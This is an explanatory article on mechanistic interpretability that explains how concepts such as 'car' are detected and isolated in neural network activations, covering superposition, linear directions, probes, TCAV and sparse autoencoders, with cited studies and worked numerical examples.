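# Isolating a Concept Inside a Neural Network and Reconstructing Its Context

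## What it means to isolate a concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. Training sets the weights that produce these numbers, and nobody assigns the numbers meanings. But a network that labels photographs correctly must distinguish cars from cats at some point in the computation. Isolating a concept means finding what represents one category, such as "car", in those numbers, and being able to change it without changing how the network handles everything else. A related question is how much of the scene around the car one can reconstruct from the same numbers. Both problems belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

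A concept here is a category that people can label in data, such as "car", "person" or "past tense". A network might also represent things outside these categories. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network predicting protein shapes may pick up on chemical structures that no one has named yet. Researchers cannot use labelled examples to find such structures.

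### Layers, units and activations

A photograph of a red car parked on a street outside a bakery enters a neural network as a grid of pixel values and passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit computes one number by multiplying numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adding the results, and typically setting a negative total to zero. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual units in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Units in the early layers responded to edges and curves, and units in later layers responded to wheels or floppy ears. The network detected cars by combining the outputs of units that responded to parts such as wheels and windows.

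A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces, and a layer usually produces many such lists for one photograph. A convolutional network like InceptionV1 produces one for each position in a coarse grid over the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares called patches and keeps one list for each. The patch with the car's front wheel has a different activation from the patch with the bakery window, so anyone who refers to "the activation for the car" has already chosen where to look. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of a single unit, therefore collects the grid positions or patches that activate the unit most, rather than whole images.

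Text works in a similar way. A language model splits the sentence "The red car stopped outside the bakery" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds one activation per token. In Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to carry information from one position to another, so the activation at "car" can also contain information about "red". If the model processes text strictly from left to right, that activation cannot contain information from "bakery", which comes later.

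### Why a concept need not have its own unit

Some units come close to representing a single concept, such as "car", but many respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that these do not share some subtle visual property, because images optimised to excite the unit contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a unit in another image classifier, ResNet50, that responds strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. A high value in the InceptionV1 unit does not establish whether there is a car in the picture, and switching the unit off to remove cars would interfere with the network's recognition of cats.

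Part of the explanation is that the units may be the wrong axes along which to look for concepts. Elhage and colleagues give an argument for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a model's input. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix *M*, and the weights that come next by the inverse of *M*, the two changes cancel. The model's outputs stay the same but each coordinate now means something different, so nothing singled out the original coordinates. The argument fails where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, because the coordinates matter to that computation. In those layers, training somewhat favors aligning concepts with units but doesn't guarantee it.

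The other part is a shortage of dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by training a small network to represent five made-up concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, as the points of a pentagon.

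Neighbouring points in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. So if one concept is present at strength 1, measuring along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31 even though the neighbour's concept is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A network can tolerate it, or filter it out with a nonlinear step, as long as few concepts occur at once. In practice few do; most photographs contain neither a car nor a violin. High-dimensional spaces also have much more room than the plane. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *n* dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare concepts are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

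It is unclear how far this applies to large networks, despite the idea's popularity. Elhage and colleagues worked with tiny networks and synthetic data, and wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses. Polysemantic units can also have causes other than superposition, such as certain penalties on the size of activations or noise during training, according to *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025).

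### Concepts as directions

If single units will not do, the next candidate is a direction: a fixed pattern across all the units of a layer, of which an activation can contain more or less. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts in this way. In its additive form, the activation for the photograph is a sum,

*a* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + …

where *w*₁ might be the direction for "car", *w*₂ the one for "street", and *x*₁ and *x*₂ say how strongly each is present.

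An invented example in two dimensions shows why one concept can need two directions. Suppose a car adds (1, 0) to the activation and a street adds (0.6, 0.8). These are writing directions, meaning the change in the activation when the concept appears and all else stays equal. If we detect cars by taking the dot product with (1, 0), an empty street scores 0.6, which is a false trace of a car. The vector (1, −0.75) works better. Its dot product is 1 with the car's direction and 0 with the street's, so it measures the amount of car exactly. This is the car's reading direction. However, adding it to an activation to insert a car would also remove about 0.94 units of street. If a third concept shares the same two dimensions, then in general no vector has a nonzero dot product with one concept's writing direction and zero with the other two.

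Researchers sometimes mean different things by "linear". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three senses: a simple classifier can read the concept, moving the activation along a direction changes the output, and the activation is a sum of such directions. Evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The claim that networks represent *all* concepts as directions looks false. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weaker claim, that networks represent *some* concepts as directions, has plenty of support, but it is nearly impossible to refute because any failure can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer,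 concept and dataset. The definition of the concept alone can decide the result. In a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99 percent. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision transformer DINO, proposes more radically that concepts are convex regions of the space instead of directions, with each image patch a blend of a few landmarks such as "rabbit", "brown" and "fluffy". Most of the methods still treat concepts as directions, which is best regarded as a working assumption.

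### Detected, used, isolated

Suppose someone has found a direction for "car". Three claims about it are worth keeping apart, each stronger than the last.

A concept is *detected* if researchers can read it from the activation. The evidence is that a probe, a small classifier trained on activations with known labels, predicts the label correctly on new examples. The concept is *used* if the network's output depends on it. Showing this requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activation and check that the output changes accordingly. The concept is *isolated* if the change affects it and leaves other concepts alone, so researchers have to measure those too.

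In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned the last two claims into a test. They give a language model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the continent with the value it has when the model processes a sentence about Tokyo. If the model answers "Asia", the part does encode the continent and the output depends on it. They then make the same replacement under the prompt "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the part encodes language as well as continent. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. Huang and colleagues add that a perfect result on both may be impossible for some pairs of attributes. A city's country, for instance, entails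 its continent, so poor isolation can be a property of the network rather than a flaw in the method.

A concept can be detectable in a network without being useful to it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task because it never varied. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences. Its accuracy on the simplest network was 82.2 percent, compared with 82.4 percent on the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50 percent for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. With embeddings that started out random, accuracy fell to about 61 percent, which is still above chance. The task gave the network no reason to use tense, but only an intervention could show that the output ignores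 it.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct case. On trials where a language model picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 73.9 percent of the time in one condition, about 37 times chance. Some philosophers would not call information a "representation" when it is present in the model but not reflected in the output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding (2023) that an activation represents a property only if the system uses information about that property for its task.

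A feature can affect a model's behavior without isolating a single concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used artificially simple sentences labelled for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area). They broke the activations of two language models into features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned vectors. Judged by correlation, most features tracked a single concept. But when the researchers turned up the feature that best matched a concept, unrelated concepts shifted in the model's last layer along with the intended one. They scored selectivity as the change in the target concept divided by the summed changes in the others, and the averages lay between 0.25 and 0.84. A score below 1 means that the side effects together outweighed the intended effect, even in this simple setting, though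 not necessarily that any one concept moved more than the target.

### This street, or streets in general

"Context" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The input context is the rest of this particular photograph, including the street and the bakery. The typical context is what usually appears with cars in the training data, such as streets, other cars and road markings.

Rebuilding the input context means making a claim about one image, which can be wrong. It requires that the activation differ depending on which street the car was on. Some of that information plausibly does spread across the image; *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports that certain tokens in DINO capture properties of the whole scene, such as its lighting or motion blur. Rebuilding the typical context requires no information from the photograph, because the network's weights can store the link between cars and streets,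 and the concept "car" is enough to retrieve it.

This makes a street weak evidence of the input context. If someone feeds the car's activation to a program that produces an image from it (a procedure called inversion) and the image shows a car on a street, the street may come from the photograph or from the network's learned association between cars and streets. The program may also have added the street itself, having learned from its own training pictures that cars stand on streets. A photograph of a car in a kitchen would be a better test, because a kitchen in the result would be evidence of the input context and a street would be evidence of the typical one.

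A concept's typical context also makes it harder to isolate. If every labelled car stands on asphalt, a probe trained to detect cars may detect asphalt instead. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two concepts that always occur together unless it makes further assumptions, though a few examples in which one occurs without the other are enough in principle. In their experiments, probe performance held steady until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.5, then got worse.

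Researchers therefore have to gather the evidence in order. They first identify the concept of the car in the activations, then remove or add it to see whether the output changes accordingly, and next check what else changed. They can say whether a reconstructed street was in the photograph only after these steps.

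## Detecting a concept with labelled examples

If people have marked the cars in a set of photographs, researchers can run a network on those photographs and look for internal numbers that rise where the marks are. Early methods searched single units, while later ones learn a direction across all the units of a layer. In both cases, the labels determine what a method can find and what it may mistake for the concept.

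### Matching units to labelled regions

A unit in a convolutional network computes one value at each position of a grid over the picture, so its values form a coarse map. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared such maps with outlines that people had drawn. They assembled Broden, a dataset that labels 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to wheels and cars, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit they set a threshold that its value exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged each map to the size of the picture, kept the region above the threshold, and scored its overlap with the region labelled as a given concept:

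IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

*M* is the unit's region in one picture, *L* is the labelled region, and the sums run over the pictures. The score, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counted as a detector of a concept if its score for that concept exceeded 0.04, and a unit that exceeded the threshold for several concepts received the label of the highest-scoring one.

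Two regions of equal size reach the cut-off of 0.04 when they share only about 8 percent of their area. But the activation threshold keeps a unit's region small, which can limit its score even when the unit responds only to the concept. If cars cover 5 percent of the pixels and a unit exceeds its threshold on 0.5 percent, all of them inside cars, the score is only 0.1. A low score can therefore come from a unit that picks out a few cars reliably or from one that often responds to something else.

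Human raters gave the automatic labels moderate support in a test on AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise scenes. People could interpret 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. For those units, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that appear in that layer.

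Bau and colleagues also tested an earlier study's claim that random combinations of units are just as interpretable as the units themselves. They randomly rotated the 256-dimensional space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which loses no information because the next layer could undo the rotation. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, so the units line up with human categories better than random directions do, at least in this network. The units are not necessarily the best directions, though, and some detected odd mixtures. One unit in GoogLeNet, another classifier, responded to both white ellipsoids and jets. Researchers later switched similar units on and off in image generators, which tests how the units affect the image as well as what they detect.

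### Combining units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, asked how much better a weighted combination of units would do. For each concept they learned one weight *w*ₖ per unit and predicted the labelled region from the sum

*M*(*x*; *w*) = σ( Σₖ *w*ₖ · 1[*A*ₖ(*x*) > *T*ₖ] ),

where the bracket is 1 at positions where unit *k* exceeds its threshold *T*ₖ and 0 elsewhere, and σ squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1. Setting all weights but one to zero gives back a single unit, so the two approaches compete on the same terms.

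Most of the experiments used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its last convolutional layer, a combination of units outlined a concept at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7 percent of concepts. It was at least as good at detecting whether a picture contained the concept for 88.1 percent. The exceptions were mostly concepts with very few training examples or very small objects. Detection accuracy levelled off at about 15 units for scenes and by about 50 for most other categories. In many pictures, the best single unit for "dog" did not overlap the dog at all, often because it never reached its threshold, but a score that pools all pictures hides these misses.

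Some units also responded to more than one concept. About 15 percent of first-layer units were each the best single match for at least 20 concepts, and one unit in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. This is the polysemanticity described in the previous section, although here the concepts have something visible in common.

The weights for a concept form a vector, and comparing these vectors shows how much the labelling matters. When Fong and Vedaldi trained on outlines, the vectors closest to "wheel" were "bicycle" (cosine 0.86) and "motorbike" (0.66). When they trained on labels for whole pictures, the closest were "headlight" (0.66), "car" (0.53), "bicycle" (0.52) and "road" (0.51). Roads are part of the typical context of wheels, though a road is neither a kind of wheel nor a part of one. In training with outlines, the road next to a wheel is a counterexample,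 whereas with picture-level labels it counts in favour of "wheel" every time the two appear together.

Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted concept vectors, as others had done with word embeddings. The concept nearest to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", as one would hope, but the cosine similarity was only 0.17, so even the best match was weak.

### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe works on the same principle as Net2Vec's picture-level vectors. It computes a score *v* · *a* + *b* from an activation *a* and classifies the concept as present when the score is positive. The vector *v* is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary between the two classes.

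Researchers can see where a concept becomes readable by training a probe at each layer. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues did this in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023). Probe accuracy for "snake" rose with depth, which makes sense because the network had to output 17 classes of snake. Accuracy for a more basic pattern, in which fine detail gives way to a smooth area, peaked in the middle layers and then fell. When the researchers removed the 10,000 training pictures that had contributed most to a concept and retrained the network, the probes were just as accurate. The concepts apparently did not depend on a few special examples, though the test set for the basic pattern had only 20 pictures.

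Konz and colleagues report two side results that give reason for caution about labels. They first tried concepts from Broden, but probes trained on them did not generalise well to ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they restricted the snake probe to a few units, nearly all the training pictures that most influenced it, for or against, had a honeycomb texture similar to snake scales, so it may partly be a probe for scales.

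Another worry is that a flexible probe, being a trained model itself, might learn the task from its examples instead of detecting information the network had already computed. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. Suppose the real task is to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "car" might be labelled a verb wherever it occurs. Because these labels follow no pattern, a probe can get them right in new sentences only by identifying each word and applying the label it memorised for that word.

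Researchers then compare the two accuracies. If the probe does nearly as well on the control task, it has enough capacity to memorise, and its success on the real task is weak evidence of how the network represents grammar. A large gap is better evidence. Linear probes have less capacity to memorise, which is one reason to prefer them. The control does not help with the problem of the wheel and the road, because a probe that reads "road" when it should read "car" is using a real pattern in the activations that happens to predict the label, rather than memorising.

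### From a probe to a class score

Kim and colleagues took the probe a step further in 2018 with a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter when a network labels a picture "tiger". We collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and train a linear probe to distinguish their activations in one layer. The normal *v* of the probe is the concept activation vector. The next step is to find out how the score for "tiger" would change if the activation moved slightly along *v*. As Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) set out in *Explaining Explainability*, this is the directional derivative

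*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*,

where *h* is the part of the network that turns the activation *a* of picture *x* into the score for "tiger". The TCAV score is the share of tiger pictures for which *S* is positive. To check that the result is not an accident, researchers repeat the procedure with vectors from probes trained on random pictures and test whether the scores differ.

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each derivative, so a class whose score reacts slightly to stripes in every picture gets the same result as one whose score reacts strongly. TCAV still provides information that a probe alone cannot, because the derivative depends on what the later layers do with the activation. But the derivative is informative about stripes only if moving along *v* changes the activation much as the appearance of stripes does, and a probe is not trained to find such a vector.

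### Reading and writing directions

The invented two-dimensional layer of the previous section, with writing directions (1, 0) for a car and (0.6, 0.8) for a road, shows how far apart the vectors can be. Suppose that roads appear in 90 percent of the pictures with a car and in 10 percent of those without one. The average activations are

with a car: (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.54, 0.72)

without a car: 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.06, 0.08)

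and the difference between them is (1.48, 0.64). This equals the car vector plus 0.8 of the road vector, because roads are 80 percentage points more common in the first group. The same holds for any number of concepts in the additive model. The difference of means is the concept's own writing direction plus each other concept's writing direction, weighted by how much more common that concept is in the first group.

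As a detector, the difference of means gives almost the same score to a car without a road (1.48) and a road without a car (1.40). It would still pass an ordinary test, because with a cut-off at 2 it answers correctly on 95 percent of a test set that is half cars, provided roads are distributed as before. It misses every car that is not on a road and makes no other errors.

The car's reading direction, (1, −0.75), gives 1 for every picture with a car and 0 for every picture without one, whether or not there is a road. The angle between it and the difference of means is about 60 degrees (cosine 0.50), yet either vector could appear in a paper as "the car direction".

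Which direction a probe finds depends partly on noise. Suppose each activation also contains random noise of equal size in all directions. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, takes the difference of means and shrinks the parts that vary a lot within each group, as roads do here. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the classifier removes most of the road part, and its direction is 10 degrees from (1, −0.75). If the standard deviation is 1, the variation in roads hardly stands out from the noise, and the classifier's direction is 58 degrees from (1, −0.75), close to the difference of means.

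We can estimate the car's writing direction by comparing only pictures that contain a road. Among these, the average activation with a car minus the average without one is exactly (1, 0). But this requires labels for roads as well as cars, and in a real network it requires labels for everything else that tends to appear with cars.

TCAV goes wrong in two ways in this example. Suppose the score for a class such as "traffic jam" is the amount of car plus twice the amount of road, so adding a car raises the score. A step along the reading direction (1, −0.75) adds 1.56 units of car but removes 0.94 units of road, so the score changes by 1.56 − 1.88, or about −0.31. The derivative is negative for every picture, and the TCAV score for "car" is 0. If we use the difference of means instead, a class that depends only on roads has a derivative of 0.8 for every picture, and its TCAV score for "car"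 is 1, the highest possible.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the writing direction the encoding direction and the reading direction the decoding direction. They note that many methods use a decoding direction where an encoding direction would be more suitable. Pahde and colleagues identified this mistake in tests like TCAV in 2024, and estimated the encoding direction by the difference of means. The car-and-road example shows that this estimate is exact only if the other concepts are equally common in both groups, or if their differences happen to cancel.

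Doumanoglou and colleagues instead learn the directions in pairs, without labels. They group activations by direction to get a set of detectors, each with its own threshold, and then estimate an encoding direction for each detector from the activations. They also use the network's weights, aligning the activations on which the detectors are uncertain with those on which the network's own predictions are uncertain. On synthetic data with known pairs, the method recovered the pairs where earlier methods failed. In real networks, where the true pairs are unknown, they used activation maximisation, a search for inputs that produce a chosen response as strongly as possible, and concluded that their encoding directions were faithful estimates. This evidence is more indirect, but the two directions are distinct regardless of how well any one method estimates them.

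### One label, several meanings

To look for these problems, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each picture contains several objects with a chosen colour, shape and texture, and trained networks on three versions of it. When colours and shapes combined freely, the concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When triangles were the only red shape, the cosine between the vectors was slightly positive. When triangles were the only red shape and were always red, the two vectors were nearly as similar to each other as each was to itself.

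In the middle version, TCAV indicated that red mattered for the class "striped triangles", which by definition depends only on stripes and shape. Nicolson and colleagues argue that the network did not use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. This supports their claim but doesn't settle it, because a network that relied on red would be more likely to accept red triangles without stripes than to miss striped triangles. Whether or not the network used red, the vector labelled "red" partly represented triangles, as the arithmetic above would predict. It also partly represented "not blue" and "not green", since the vectors for colours that exclude each other tended to have negative cosines.

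A concept's vector in one layer also need not correspond to its vector in the next. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding the first to the earlier activation has the same effect, for every input, as adding the second to the later activation. They proved that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly with each step along the first vector. Real layers are unlikely to meet this condition. For "striped" in ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, they could not eliminate the mismatch even by optimising the second vector to do so. The ordinary concept vectors still matched better than random ones.

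The mismatch can change the conclusion. Probes detected "striped" with over 96 percent accuracy in every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested. TCAV on a late layer indicated that stripes raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while TCAV on earlier layers indicated that these classes are insensitive to stripes. Such conflicts were a minority. Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement across layers from 0, when the layers split evenly on the direction of the effect, to 1, when the direction is the same in every layer. The average was 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, and 14 percent of the scores were 0.5 or lower.

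A concept vector can also encode position. If every striped object in the training pictures is on the left, the vector comes to represent "stripes on the left". This can happen because TCAV's vector has a separate entry for each unit at each grid position. Net2Vec prevents it by using the same weight for a unit at every position. Nicolson and colleagues used the effect to show that a network trained to find striped triangles on the left treated stripes differently depending on where they were. The vector for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the one for stripes on the right often did no better than random.

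The choice of examples *without* the concept also affects a probe's accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and probed it for features that dermatologists look for. When they used random skin pictures as the negative examples, the probes reached only 50 to 65 percent accuracy, where 50 is chance. When they used pictures in which experts had marked the feature as absent, the probes reached 60 to 75 percent. Probes for irrelevant things, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80 to 90 percent.

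### One vector per picture

All these methods assume that one vector can stand for a concept. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) instead fit a separate vector to each picture, using the Net2Vec procedure on one picture at a time. For a photograph with a car, they look for weights on the layer's units such that the weighted sum of the activation maps reproduces the car's outline. They then look for clusters among the resulting vectors.

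The experiments covered six networks, three convolutional and three based on transformers, and three datasets. MS COCO and PASCAL VOC are standard collections of everyday scenes, and the third dataset was 165 pictures of capybaras, which were absent from the training data of all six networks. On MS COCO, five of the networks had an average overlap between the fitted region and the true outline of 0.55 to 0.77 in every layer compared. The sixth, SWIN, first processes a picture in separate windows, and in its earliest layer the fit failed for 96.7 percent of the pictures.

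The vectors for "car" formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars, which a single "car" vector would average together. Vectors for different labels also overlapped. In DETR, a network that locates objects, this happened with "car", "bus" and "truck", while other clusters mixed bicycles with motorcycles and capybaras with bears. Some of the overlap comes from the data rather than the network, because annotators had labelled certain vehicles as both a car and a truck.

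These results suggest that a single "car direction" is a simplification, although Mikriukov and colleagues fit and score each vector on the same picture and do not expect it to find cars in other pictures. The fitting procedure also weights the object and the background differently depending on the object's size. Because near and distant cars differ in size, this weighting may contribute to the split between them.

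The vectors also depend on the surroundings by design. Each one captures what distinguishes a particular object from its background, so a cat on a sofa gets a different vector from the same cat next to a dog. Mikriukov and colleagues use this to search for similar objects in similar settings, with only partial success. One query with people playing baseball returned people in all sorts of sports, including skiing, regardless of the stadium. This dependence on the background is relevant to reconstructing context, but it does not show that the activation at the object contains information about the scene, because the fitting procedure used the background's activations to choose the vector.

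### Distances between categories

Researchers can also measure how far apart whole categories are, without finding directions. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) averaged the activations for 100 pictures per category in the last layer before the output of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They then measured how much each picture's activation pattern differed from each average. Pictures of cats, dogs and cars were closest to the average of their own category, and cats and dogs were closer to each other than cats were to cars. Pictures of rangoli, a South Asian floor art that is not an ImageNet class, varied much more among themselves.

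Surroundings also mattered. Photographs of Turkish roads were further from the average for Indian roads than other Indian photographs were, and the two sets differed in vegetation, vehicles and road markings. Sleeping and standing cats were about equally far from the average sleeping cat. Something people would call one concept can therefore shift with its context but stay stable when the pose changes.

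Ponde and colleagues then tested language models by dividing the average distance between sentences from different categories by the average distance within a category, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. For computer science and Shakespeare, the ratio was 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 1.49 in the older BERT. For hateful and non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election, it was 1.01 in both models. They interpreted this as a collapse of the distinction between hateful and non-hateful tweets inside the models.

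That conclusion is too strong, because average distance in a large space can hide a difference confined to a few dimensions. For example, two categories might vary randomly in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, while their means differ by 6 in just one. The ratio of average distances would then be about 1.01, the same as for the tweets, but a linear probe that reads that one dimension would make a mistake only about once in 700 cases. The tweets may well be hard to tell apart in these models, particularly since human annotators often disagree about them. But showing that a linear probe can't separate them would require testing one on held-out tweets, and even then a nonlinear probe might succeed.

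On its own, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the layer. Two networks could be identical up to the layer with cars and roads, after which one uses the amount of car in its output and the other multiplies it by zero. Every probe of that layer would give the same result in both networks, because a probe doesn't involve later layers. Perfect accuracy also doesn't mean that the concept is separate from others. The direction (1, −0.75) detects every car without error, even though the car and road vectors it distinguishes have a cosine of 0.6.

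## Finding concepts without labels

A probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains on activations without labels. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. If activations are sums of a few concept directions, as the additive model assumes, an SAE might recover those directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

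An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For each dictionary entry, or feature, the encoder has a vector *e*ᵢ and computes how much of the feature the activation *a* contains. The decoder multiplies that amount by the feature's dictionary vector *d*ᵢ and adds up the results:

*z*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · (*a* − *b*))

*â* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a learned offset and *â* is the reconstructed activation. In the terms of the previous section, *e*ᵢ is a reading direction and *d*ᵢ is a writing direction, so an SAE learns both. Training adjusts all of these vectors to minimise the loss

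*L* = |*a* − *â*|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, which pushes most amounts to zero. Dictionary vectors typically have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the vectors longer and the amounts smaller.

In the two-dimensional layer from before, a car adds (1, 0) and a road adds (0.6, 0.8), so a picture with 1 unit of car and 2 units of road has the activation (2.2, 1.6). A dictionary for this layer could contain these two vectors and a third, (−0.6, 0.8), for trees, with an offset of zero. If the encoder vectors are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1, 0.5), their dot products with the activation are 1, 2 and −1.4. The encoder sets the negative one to zero, and the decoder computes 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which matches the activation exactly.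 With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.3, all of it from the penalty.

The same encoder makes a mistake on a picture that contains only a tree. The activation is (−0.6, 0.8), the dot products are −1.2, 1 and 1, and the reconstruction is (0, 1.6), which includes a road that isn't in the picture. One unit of tree would have reconstructed the activation exactly. A search over all combinations would find that answer, but it would have to run separately for every activation, whereas an encoder needs a single step.

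Researchers have tried several other sparsity rules. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest amounts and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 1, the SAE above would keep the road and lose the car. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of activations, so a crowded picture can use more features than an empty one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, whose smaller groups of features must also reconstruct the activation by themselves.

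The features have no names at first. To name one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so. This can be misleading. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked at the feature that best matched the label "sports ball" in one SAE. The four pictures that activated it most all had to do with tennis, but only two clearly showed a ball. The feature may represent tennis, a common context for balls, rather than balls themselves.

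### Merging, splitting and absorption

An SAE's features may not match concepts even when its reconstruction is perfect. The picture of a car on a road needed amounts of 1 and 2, for a total of 3. If such pictures are common, the dictionary might instead merge cars and roads, which the layer represents separately, into one vector that points toward these pictures, roughly (0.81, 0.59). One feature with an amount of 2.72 then gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty, and under a TopK rule it takes up one place instead of two.

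A similar calculation explains absorption, in which a general feature is inactive where a more specific one is active. Suppose a car adds (1, 0) to the activation and a taxi adds a further (0, 1). A taxi is naturally described as 1 unit of "car" and 1 unit of "taxi", for a total of 2. But if the taxi feature has the dictionary vector (0.71, 0.71), an amount of 1.41 reconstructs the activation without the car feature. Because 1.41 is less than 2, the loss is lower if the car feature is active for every car except taxis. Someone who names the car feature from the pictures that activate it most will see only cars and won't notice that taxis are missing. If they use the feature to find or remove cars, they will miss the taxis.

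Splitting divides one concept among several narrower features, such as near cars, distant cars and parked cars. To measure something close to this, Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from DINOv2 and from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and compared the features with human annotations. They used bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and MS COCO, which has 80 kinds of object. They counted a feature as active whenever its value was above zero and scored the match by F1. This score combines the share of the feature's pictures that have the attribute with the share of the attribute's pictures that activate the feature, and is 1 for a perfect match.

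They then let several features represent an attribute together. A greedy procedure picks the feature that best matches the labelled pictures, then repeatedly adds the one that best matches the pictures not yet covered, until F1 stops improving. The set counts as active if any of its features is active. Sets of up to three features matched the annotations better than single features for every type of SAE. With a limit of 20 features, the procedure used five or fewer for half of the bird attributes and rarely used more than ten.

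These counts are only a rough measure of splitting, because the procedure also adds features that improve the score by chance. It can't identify a concept that requires two features to be active at once. If one feature represents stripes and another represents bellies, a striped belly activates both, but the procedure would also count a striped wing, which activates only one of them.

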